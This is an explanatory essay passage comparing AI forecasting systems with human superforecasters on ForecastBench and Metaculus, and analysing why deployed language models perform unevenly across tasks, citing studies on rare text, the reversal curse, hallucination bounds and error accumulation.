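Dataset questions suit machines because answering them well mostly means looking up a lot of data and working out how often something has happened before. Market questions more often require judgment about a one-off event.

People and AI systems have answered different questions, so the benchmark adjusts scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's, so a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's data, reports that 39 superforecasters took part on a single day in July 2024. On the 57 of their market questions that have since resolved, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, giving them an adjusted score of −0.0173.

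### Parity in July and a win in September

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, which means a gap at least as large as the observed one would turn up 41% of the time if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The p-values were 0.16 and 0.15 for two entries from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

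A high p-value shows only that the data don't reveal a difference, and with so few human answers on market questions, a real difference could easily go unnoticed. The Institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. But on market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast, which no AI system had done before. On a preliminary leaderboard that counts only dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

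In September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The Hindustan Times reported that hundreds of entrants forecast such things as the price of Brent crude and whether an American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Jeffrey Liang, who spent less than 150 hours on his system, beat four startups that had together raised over $15 million.

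The Cup's entrants aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes recent tournament successes as "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests. A year earlier, the same writer said language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close.

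Metaculus (2026) announced in February that its best forecasters, whom it calls Pros, were still ahead of AI systems, and projected that AI systems would pass them by mid-2027. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), which draws together Metaculus's analyses up to May, reports that a team of Pros beat a team of the best AI systems in all four quarterly comparisons on shared questions. Their lead was statistically significant in three of the four and largest in the last. These comparisons have a stronger design than ForecastBench's, because both sides answered the same questions at about the same time. But the last comparison covered the second quarter of 2025, over a year before the September win, so it is weak evidence about the newest systems.

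### The baseline from 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objects that the July result compares constantly improving AI systems with people's answers from two years earlier. Its *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. Superforecasters normally discuss a question and revise their answers as news comes in, and teams consistently outperformed individuals in earlier research.

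A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 article pointed out that the human score comes from the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. A single AI system therefore has to match something better than a typical superforecaster. But combining forecasts into a median is different from having forecasters discuss a question, and the benchmark doesn't measure what a team could do with a week to work on one.

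It is harder to say whether the age of the superforecaster baseline favours the AI systems or the people. Superforecasters now use AI tools and may have improved. But they earned their score by beating 2024 market prices, and prices may be harder to beat now that AI systems also trade.

The published scores have also caused confusion. ForecastBench converts its adjusted scores to a Brier Index, on which a constant forecast of 50% scores about 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reported that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August, the superforecasters had 75.6 and Cassi's system had 76.6. Dominus shows that the superforecasters' score fell by 4.7 points although their forecasts had not changed, because the conversion depends on the difficulty of all the questions asked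 so far.

A new round with superforecasters would settle much of this. The Institute planned one for autumn 2026, but as of 4 December it did not appear to have published results.

### Beating the market price

Each market question comes with the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due. A price of 36 cents for a contract that pays a dollar implies a 36% chance, so a system could score fairly well by repeating that probability. Good Judgment cites the Institute's earlier finding that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

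Dominus tested 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, against the market. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price. None was clearly more accurate after a correction for multiple tests, which is needed because a few of 527 forecasters will beat the market by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Each would pass an ordinary significance test on its own (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017), and Dominus thinks it is fair to judge them separately because others had singled out both before the analysis.

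Dominus says that no forecaster demonstrably beat the price it was shown, but the test used a harder benchmark, the price on the day forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer than the one in the prompt and slightly more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077 instead of 0.084). In a simpler comparison of published scores, 69 of 273 leaderboard entries did better than a forecaster who just copied the price in the prompt, though luck may account for some of them.

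The objection also applies to people. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right. If failing the corrected test means a forecaster lacks foresight, the superforecasters lack it as well. Half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which left little room for anyone to improve on those prices.

Simple systems do worse in this analysis. ForecastBench tests its own baseline models, which can't look up news, with and without the market price. Their median Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9, so the models apparently used other people's forecasts but made them slightly less accurate.

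Trading profits are some evidence that the best systems forecast better than the market. The Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and people hear about the best returns much more often than about losses. A portfolio run by another company, FutureSearch, gained 6% between June and September.

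The *Financial Times* compared forecasts of the US central bank's interest rate decisions from an AI system, the market and superforecasters. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market and relied heavily on market-based figures, while superforecasters had consistently beaten the market. In September 2025, for example, superforecasters were certain of a rate cut, while the market-implied probability was a little over 90%. The cut came, but correctly predicting one event that nearly everyone expected is weak evidence of better judgment.

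### Conditional and long-range questions

To decide what to do, people often want answers to conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win the next election. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander reports a conversation with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, who had tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The staff expected gradual improvement and thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters. This evidence is second-hand and partly out of date, and the Institute was working on a new benchmark.

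Even a perfect conditional forecast might not help with the decision, for the same reason that the hospital's records didn't show what the drug did. A bad economy could both help the Democrats win and cause a crash. To study this problem, the Institute is using Freeciv, a free strategy game in which researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and see how the outcome differs.

Long-range forecasts are harder to check because their outcomes can take decades to arrive, while the Metaculus Cup covers about four months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that people still have an edge on questions about the coming years, though nobody has tested this rigorously. Vintage language models, which are trained only on text from before a past date, could shorten the wait because decades of later outcomes are already known, but they are still far weaker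 than the systems in these contests.

Alexander says that both people and AI systems also keep underestimating progress in AI itself, perhaps because forecasters usually start from how often something happened in the past. One of his examples is a forecast from summer 2026 that gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems in mathematics that year.

### What the competing systems are

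An AI superforecaster is usually a commercial model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a program that guides it through a long research process. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three helper agents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%, citing reasons including the variety of cold viruses and the time needed for clinical trials.

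Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each and discards irrelevant or outdated results. Several models then make forecasts, and another model weighs their reasoning and gives the final probability. Preseen's system read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia. Few human forecasters could do that, but it shows skill at research more than foresight.

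According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the added structure helped the five best systems in a Metaculus tournament in autumn 2025 as much as about nine months of progress in the underlying models would have. But in the first four quarters of Metaculus's tournaments for AI systems, the choice of underlying model mattered most, and some very simple systems built on leading models finished in the top five. This suggests that much of the skill is in the model, but it doesn't show how much of that skill came from pretraining.

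Giving a model more information doesn't always improve its forecasts. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, tested four models from 2025 on 150 questions without search, then gave them up to ten news snippets per question. Without the news, the models were right on 84–88% of geopolitical questions but only 40–56% of financial ones. News raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on finance from 40% to 68%, but lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on entertainment from 68% to 40%. In one case, a model correctly predicted that applications for an academic programme called MATS would open in March, then changed its answer after reading about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same acronym.

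Each category had only 25 questions, so differences of 10 percentage points could easily be chance. The study's Brier scores are also suspect. GPT-4.1 got 88% of the geopolitical questions right but had a Brier score of 0.40. A forecaster who always picks the answer they consider likelier can't do worse than 0.34 with that accuracy, so some of the confidence figures probably didn't mean what the scoring assumed.

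### Training a model to forecast

Developers can also train a model directly on forecasting, as Chandak and colleagues did by reinforcement learning on their 50,000 news questions. Their model, OpenForecaster, makes several attempts at each question, each ending with an answer and a probability *q* that the answer is right. Another model checks the answers against what happened. Training then makes attempts that earned more than the average reward for that question more likely and the others less likely, so nobody has to write examples of good reasoning.

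The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \big(1-(1-q)^2\big) & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -q^2 & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

If the answer has a chance *r* of being right and the model reports confidence *q*, the average reward is *r* + 2*rq* − *q*². This is highest when *q* equals *r*, so the model does best by reporting its honest confidence.

The extra 1 for a right answer encourages the model to attempt hard questions. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.0525 on average with the extra 1 but only 0.0025 without it, so without it the model would gain almost nothing by looking for such an answer. When Chandak and colleagues left out the extra 1, the model answered "Unknown" to about 40% of questions, compared with about 4% under the full reward. When they rewarded accuracy alone, the model was poorly calibrated.

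On 302 test questions, the trained 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, which is about 15 times its size. Similar training raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 25 percentage points. Calibration also improved on general knowledge and science questions unrelated to forecasting. Separately, giving models five short passages of news from at least a month before the outcome improved accuracy by 9–18%.

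Fifty thousand questions is a tiny amount of text compared with the pretraining data, so a gain this large suggests that pretraining had already supplied much of the relevant information and the models learned to use it. Some of the gain may also come from adapting to the question format.

A contest score therefore reflects pretraining, post-training, current news, other people's forecasts and a good deal of engineering. The contests can show that a system containing a text predictor forecasts well. To find out what text prediction contributes, researchers would have to test base models without these additions, as one study of epidemic forecasts did.

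### When more capable models forecast worse

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow faster and faster but may suddenly change course, like infections in an epidemic. Most ForecastBench-style scoring would miss this because it checks only one threshold, such as whether cases will exceed 2,000.

Merrill and colleagues instead asked each model for five values that the outcome had a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of falling below. They scored the answers with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

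$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F,y)=\int \big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}[z\ge y]\big)^2\,dz$$

Here *y* is the outcome and *F*(*z*) is the forecast probability of a value of *z* or less. The term 𝟙[*z* ≥ *y*] is 1 when *z* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. The score adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold *z*, and lower is better.

Suppose two models forecast an epidemic's daily cases, and the actual number is 1,000. The first model gave a 20% chance of more than 2,000 cases and a 10% chance of more than 3,000. The second gave a 15% chance of more than 2,000 and a 10% chance of more than 300,000. Lower is better for both the Brier score and CRPS. At the 2,000 threshold, the second model has the better Brier score, 0.0225 compared with 0.04. But if each model's probabilities fall evenly between its two thresholds, the range between them adds about 23 to the first model's CRPS and about 4,700 to the second's.

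The researchers ranked up to 30 models by Epoch AI's index of general capability and compared that ranking with the models' ranking by forecasting performance. A correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 would mean that they always forecast worse.

| Series | How far ahead | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | up to 210 days | −0.62 |
| Straight-line growth with a sudden drop | up to 210 days | +0.61 |
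| Strategy game | shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Strategy game | longest horizon | −0.42 |
| US measles, 1928–1962 | 2 weeks | +0.64 |
| US measles, 1928–1962 | 16 weeks | −0.42 |
| COVID-19 in 60 countries | up to 210 days | −0.54 |
| House prices in 19 US cities | 36 months | −0.67 |
| Hyperinflation, 12 episodes | 12–48 months | −0.59 |

The straight-line series also had crashes, so the problem requires accelerating growth as well as a crash. Recent influenza data, which rises less explosively, showed no such effect. On yes-or-no questions about the strategy game, the correlation was +0.45, so anyone looking only at those would have concluded that the more capable models were better forecasters.

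Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because they knew the trends had turned, so these results can't show how often the problem would arise in practice. The measles data is better evidence because it includes every usable season. But without three models from one company, Mistral, the correlation at 16 weeks shrinks to about −0.20 and is no longer statistically significant.

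At 16 weeks, only 21% of measles outcomes on average fell below the value that should have covered 90% of them, so most forecasts were too low. More capable models came closer to 90%, so they weren't simply overconfident. Their CRPS was worse because some of their highest values were far too high, and the score penalises such errors in proportion to their size. Whether that makes them worse forecasters depends on the use. These errors could matter greatly to a hospital planning for the worst case, but hardly at all to someone who only wants to know whether cases will rise.

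In most of these tests, the models received numbers without labels, so they had no indication that the data described an epidemic. Naming the country and start date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39, though more capable models may have memorised how the pandemic went. Naming the series made no difference for hyperinflation, even though models identified the crisis in 46 of 48 cases when asked directly about the episodes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its forecast of prices in Brazil that a currency reform could stabilise them, but it still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

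To separate size from post-training, Merrill and colleagues compared four versions of Llama 3.1 on 100 simulated epidemics. They gave each model the first 60 numbers and let it continue the sequence ten times, which is next-token prediction in its plainest form. These are the CRPS results at 210 days:

| Model | Median | Average without the most extreme series |
|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, base | 190 | 3,100 |
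| 70 billion parameters, post-trained | 230 | 1.1 million |
| 405 billion parameters, base | 680 | 67,000 |
| 405 billion parameters, post-trained | 23,000 | 3.6 × 10¹⁶ |

Larger size and post-training each made the forecasts worse, and the two together made them far worse than either did alone. Post-training multiplied the error at least tenfold on 41% of the epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. Many of the forecasts were impossible because the simulated populations had at most a million people, though that limit could not be determined from the models' input. On straight-line series without a crash, all four versions were about equally accurate.

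The post-training result is hard to interpret, because a chat model isn't normally used to continue a bare list of numbers, and Meta's post-training combines several methods. The comparison of base models is easier to interpret. The larger model's median error was 3.6 times the smaller one's, although larger models generally predict text better. So one base model can predict text better than another and still be worse at forecasting a particular kind of event. The planned ForecastBench questions that require a range of values as an answer should show whether the problem persists in newer systems with search and more context.

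### From matching the best people to far exceeding them

An AI system that only matches superforecasters is still very useful. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. But the evidence that AI systems have better foresight than superforecasters is thin. On market questions, Cassi's adjusted score was better than the superforecasters' by 0.0047, and the 95% confidence interval around each score was about seven times as wide as that gap.

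It may be possible to forecast much better than superforecasters do, although chance and chaos make a perfect score impossible. In 2015, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. An AI system with the same fivefold advantage over superforecasters would predict events 1,500 days ahead, or about four years, as reliably as they do 300 days ahead. A four-month tournament is too short to test whether any system can do this.

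## Why deployed models are uneven across tasks

AI systems can now forecast about as well as superforecasters on many questions, yet one forecast prices during a hyperinflation that were millions of times too high. Deployed models also perform unevenly in other fields. This unevenness is hard to reconcile with the idea that predicting text well requires a general understanding of the world, because such an understanding should help with most tasks at once.

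### Contrasts among the systems of 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scores 98% on Tier 4, the hardest level of Epoch AI's mathematics test FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the same model solved only 2 of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. It had one attempt at each, with a budget of $300. Four other leading models solved none.

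The two tests differ in more than difficulty. The Tier 4 problems have known answers, while nobody had solved any of the Erdős problems when Epoch chose them in August. The model also had to write each Erdős proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. An AI proof about another Erdős problem filled 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose but took 1.2 million lines in Lean. Counting further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved 5 of the 68 problems, at a total cost of over $220,000.

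Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of its problems by 29 October. OpenAI published many of these solutions in a release of over 700 proofs. The count includes every solution, regardless of method or budget, so it isn't any one model's score. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave Astra ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Astra got seven right, but expert reviewers found the citations adequate in only four of its answers.

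ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. The harness is the program that connects the model to the game, and it accounts for most of the difference. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed to preserve the model's reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

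Research agents have an even wider gap between skills. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model, and separate credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers rejected both of the agents' papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. These reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, which may have biased them, and two papers is a small sample. A rerun of one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failures.

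### Common text and rare text

Models may do worse on some tasks because the right answer is unlike most text. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sentences but only 13% when they were unlikely ones, even though the decoding procedure is the same for both.

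GPT-4 also did worse with uncommon ciphers. On the internet, ciphers that shift each letter by 13 places in the alphabet are over 100 times more common than those that shift by 12. When McCoy and colleagues used a 12-place shift to encode a sentence about something that hadn't been planned from the beginning, GPT-4 incorrectly decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

For a text predictor, leaning towards common sentences is a sensible way to handle uncertainty. Write *x* for the coded message and *y* for a possible answer. Bayes' rule gives

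$$P(y\mid x) \propto P(x\mid y)\,P(y)$$

Suppose the network decodes imperfectly, so that the evidence favours the right answer over a wrong one by only 20 to 1. If the wrong answer is 100 times more common in text, the overall odds favour it by 5 to 1. If better decoding raised the strength of the evidence to 10,000 to 1, the overall odds would favour the right answer by 100 to 1, even though the wrong answer is still more common in text.

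So the effect should fade as models get better at a task, and return when the task gets harder. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found roughly this pattern in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, which tested o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before answering. It decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. It formed acronyms from the second letters of words almost as accurately as from the first letters, but used far more tokens. It also sorted words into reverse alphabetical order about as well as into the usual order, but did worse at reverse order when the researchers made the task harder by using only words that began with "i".

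o1-preview dates from September 2024, so these figures may not describe current systems. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models have become much better at unfamiliar tasks. With OpenAI's features, it used fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, as The Decoder reported. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real problems don't.

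A bias towards common text could distort a model's forecasts, because people don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen. Newspapers report fatal airliner crashes but almost never safe landings. A model that can't estimate the true rate of an event may rely instead on how often the event appears in text.

In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist expected models to be unreliable for a related reason. On this view, a network learns simple regularities, such as grammar, and uses them to store a huge number of examples in compressed form. A computer can compress an advanced maths textbook without understanding the maths, and a network might likewise lower its loss on proofs and programs by storing pieces of them. It might sort a short list of numbers by combining partly stored programming tutorials, then fail on a longer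 list because it never learned a general method.

Nostalgebraist thought a network's loss could keep falling for a long time without exposing this weakness, because the network had so much left to memorise. That looks too pessimistic as a forecast about AI systems in general. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* notes that high-school maths was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, and that by the end of 2025 systems were solving problems meant for top experts. A model also couldn't have memorised proofs of conjectures that nobody had proved. But Nostalgebraist's argument was about what networks learn from predicting text. Nostalgebraist suspected that real reasoning would need an outer process that lets the model propose ideas, check them and discard the bad ones. Developers have since trained models to do something like this, so the success of reasoning models doesn't refute the argument about text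 prediction alone.

### Facts learned in one direction

A model can answer a question about a fact correctly but fail when the question is reversed. Lukas Berglund and colleagues named this the reversal curse in 2023. They asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents, such as Tom Cruise and his mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. GPT-4 named the parent correctly 79% of the time when given the celebrity, but named the celebrity only 33% of the time when given the parent.

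People write much more about celebrities than about their parents, which might explain that gap. So the researchers trained models on invented facts, such as "Uriah Hawthorne composed 'Abyssal Melodies'". When the name always came first in training, the models couldn't name the composer when given the title. They gave the right name no more probability than a random one.

The training objective explains why a model can learn a fact in one direction but not the other. When a network trains on "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies", each step makes a word more likely given the words before it. The name comes before the title, so the network never has to predict the name from the title, and training on this sentence doesn't reward learning that link. If the sentence is in the prompt, a model can usually answer in either direction because it can look back at the sentence.

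Search tools often avoid the problem, and it is less of a problem for well-known facts, which writers state in both orders. It remains a problem for obscure facts that a model has to recall from training, and these can matter in forecasting. For example, articles about a little-known deputy may give her name first and then her experience. A model asked who might become the next finance minister might then fail to name her, even if it would rate her as a strong candidate when someone suggested her.

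### Facts with no pattern

Some facts can't be inferred from others. For example, you can't work out a stranger's birthday from their name. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that a base model that fits its training text well must therefore write some falsehoods.

They connect writing true answers to the easier task of recognising them. Write *V* for the set of valid answers to a question and *E* for the set of plausible wrong ones. Now use the model as a judge of answers, half of them genuine and half picked at random from *E*. The judge accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|. Kalai and colleagues prove that

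$$\text{err}_{\text{write}} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err_write is the chance that the model writes a wrong answer, and err_judge is how often the judge is wrong. The term *δ* measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the answers the judge accepts and how often those answers occur in real text.

For a birthday, there is one valid date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information about the person gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date, which makes it wrong half the time. Since it accepts nothing, *δ* is zero. By the bound, the model will write a wrong date at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, of the time, which is about how often a random guess is wrong.

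A model that always wrote "I don't know" would avoid these errors. But biographies rarely contain that phrase, so *δ* would be close to 1 and the model would predict text poorly.

Kalai and colleagues also estimate how often such errors should occur. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthdays appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that about 20% of new birthday statements will then probably concern people whose birthdays haven't appeared at all.

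Developers can reduce these errors by training a model to abstain or giving it a search tool. But a model that gives each date a probability of 1/365 is predicting as well as it can from what it has read. The falsehood appears only when someone samples a single date and treats it as a claim. Even a forecaster with perfect probabilities will often be wrong when forced to name one winner of an open race. The argument is therefore a reason to ask a model for probabilities, but it doesn't show that the model lacks foresight.

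### Computation per token

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. A network with 80 layers can do about 80 steps in sequence before it has to output the next token, whether that token is "the" or the answer to a long calculation. Wider layers let the network do more work in parallel, but not more steps in sequence.

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone swaps two of the cups 1,000 times. A model with 80 layers can't follow the swaps one by one if it has to name the right cup immediately. It could combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in about ten rounds, but it would have to learn this method. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's results imply that, if a widely believed conjecture in computer science is true, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the problem for every number of swaps. But each step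 is easy if the model writes down the ball's position after every swap.

Written reasoning can help a model only if it is still available when the model needs it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the official harness, which, according to The Decoder, discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company retained the reasoning and condensed older context, Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved more than the first.

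TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* warns that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% although the scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. The article also reports that Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's features even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". More reasoning doesn't always help, since Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness at "none" and only 17.5% at "low".

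### Errors that accumulate

Writing out more steps also gives a model more chances to go wrong. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in 2023 that this is a fatal flaw in models that write one token at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the probability that an answer of *n* tokens is correct is

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With *e* = 0.001 and *n* = 1,000, this is 37%. With 10,000 tokens, it is less than 0.01%.

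A model can go back and correct a wrong sign in a calculation, but the formula assumes that errors are permanent and independent of each other. If the model fixes nine out of ten errors, the chance of a correct 1,000-token answer rises from 37% to 90%. Errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly, because the earlier text nearly determines many of the tokens in a proof, and most of the risk lies in a few choices.

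Epoch's repeated runs of Astra on the Erdős problems suggest that random slips weren't the main reason it failed. Astra solved five problems. It solved one in all six attempts, another in all four, and the other three in only some attempts. All 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed. If random slips were the main cause, more problems would have had mixed results. One successful attempt took 15 hours, so a long run needn't end in failure, at least when a proof checker can catch mistakes.

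Kirgis and colleagues' research agents had a less reliable check. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats rather than starting again with a better idea. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that, even though they finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

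LeCun's formula also doesn't explain the path-star failure, in which the network never learns the crucial first step, but it does help explain why abilities can appear suddenly. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a model can't correct its errors. At 90% accuracy per step, it almost never succeeds. At 99% it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. Over the same range, success on a single-step task rises only from 90% to 99.9%. A steadily improving model can therefore be very good at short tasks while still failing almost all long ones, which may be one reason why test scores follow the loss so irregularly.

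### Training aimed at selected tasks

In November 2025, Sutskever told Dwarkesh Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", which he found hard to reconcile with their test scores. He gave the example of asking a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when asked to fix that one, it brings back the first.

Sutskever suggested that the choice of training tasks was one possible cause. In pretraining, developers use nearly all the text they can get, but for reinforcement learning they have to choose tasks, and they may choose ones that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and said that a student who did well after only 100 hours would probably have the better career.

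This explanation fits the gap between models' engineering and research abilities. A computer can check whether a program runs or a proof is valid, so developers can automatically reward models for both, but a computer can't easily check whether a research question is worth pursuing. The gap may also exist because good research takes longer and leaves less of a written record of the decisions behind it.

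Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that Astra leads on maths benchmarks but trails Claude Fable 5.1 on software engineering, where it scores 164 to Claude's 167 on Epoch's index. Both models were first trained on next-token prediction, so the difference probably comes from their data or post-training, though the gap is small.

Whatever their cause, such gaps can close quickly. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on Tier 4 in early 2026, while Fable 5 scored 88% by the middle of the year. Epoch corrected the problems between the two results, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

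### What unevenness counts against

Progress has been fastest on tasks with clear goals and results that are easy to check, such as expert maths problems and unfamiliar games. It has been slower on tasks that depend on judging what is worth doing or when to give up on an approach. The evidence for the slower progress is weaker, because Kirgis and colleagues tested only two papers and didn't test Astra.

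Forecasting falls in between, because developers can train models on short-range forecasts much more easily than on long-range ones. A model trained on short-range forecasts could become excellent at predicting the next few months without becoming much better at predicting the next decade.

Most of these failures count against the learning and elicitation steps of the argument. Rare text, limited computation and narrow training affect what a network learns. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 came from the same underlying model, so they show how much elicitation can matter. The reversal curse also limits the reward step, because a sentence that gives a person's name before the description doesn't reward a network for learning to recall the name from the description.

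This unevenness is consistent with the claim that a nearly perfect text predictor would have superhuman foresight, because today's models are far from perfect predictors. A model that can't decode an unlikely message, for example, has a high excess loss on that message. But such messages are so rare that the failure barely affects the average loss, and poor forecasts barely affect it either. Unevenness therefore undermines the inference from a low average loss to superhuman foresight. It also undermines the inference from superhuman results in mathematics, because a model could solve every problem in FrontierMath and still be a mediocre forecaster of elections.
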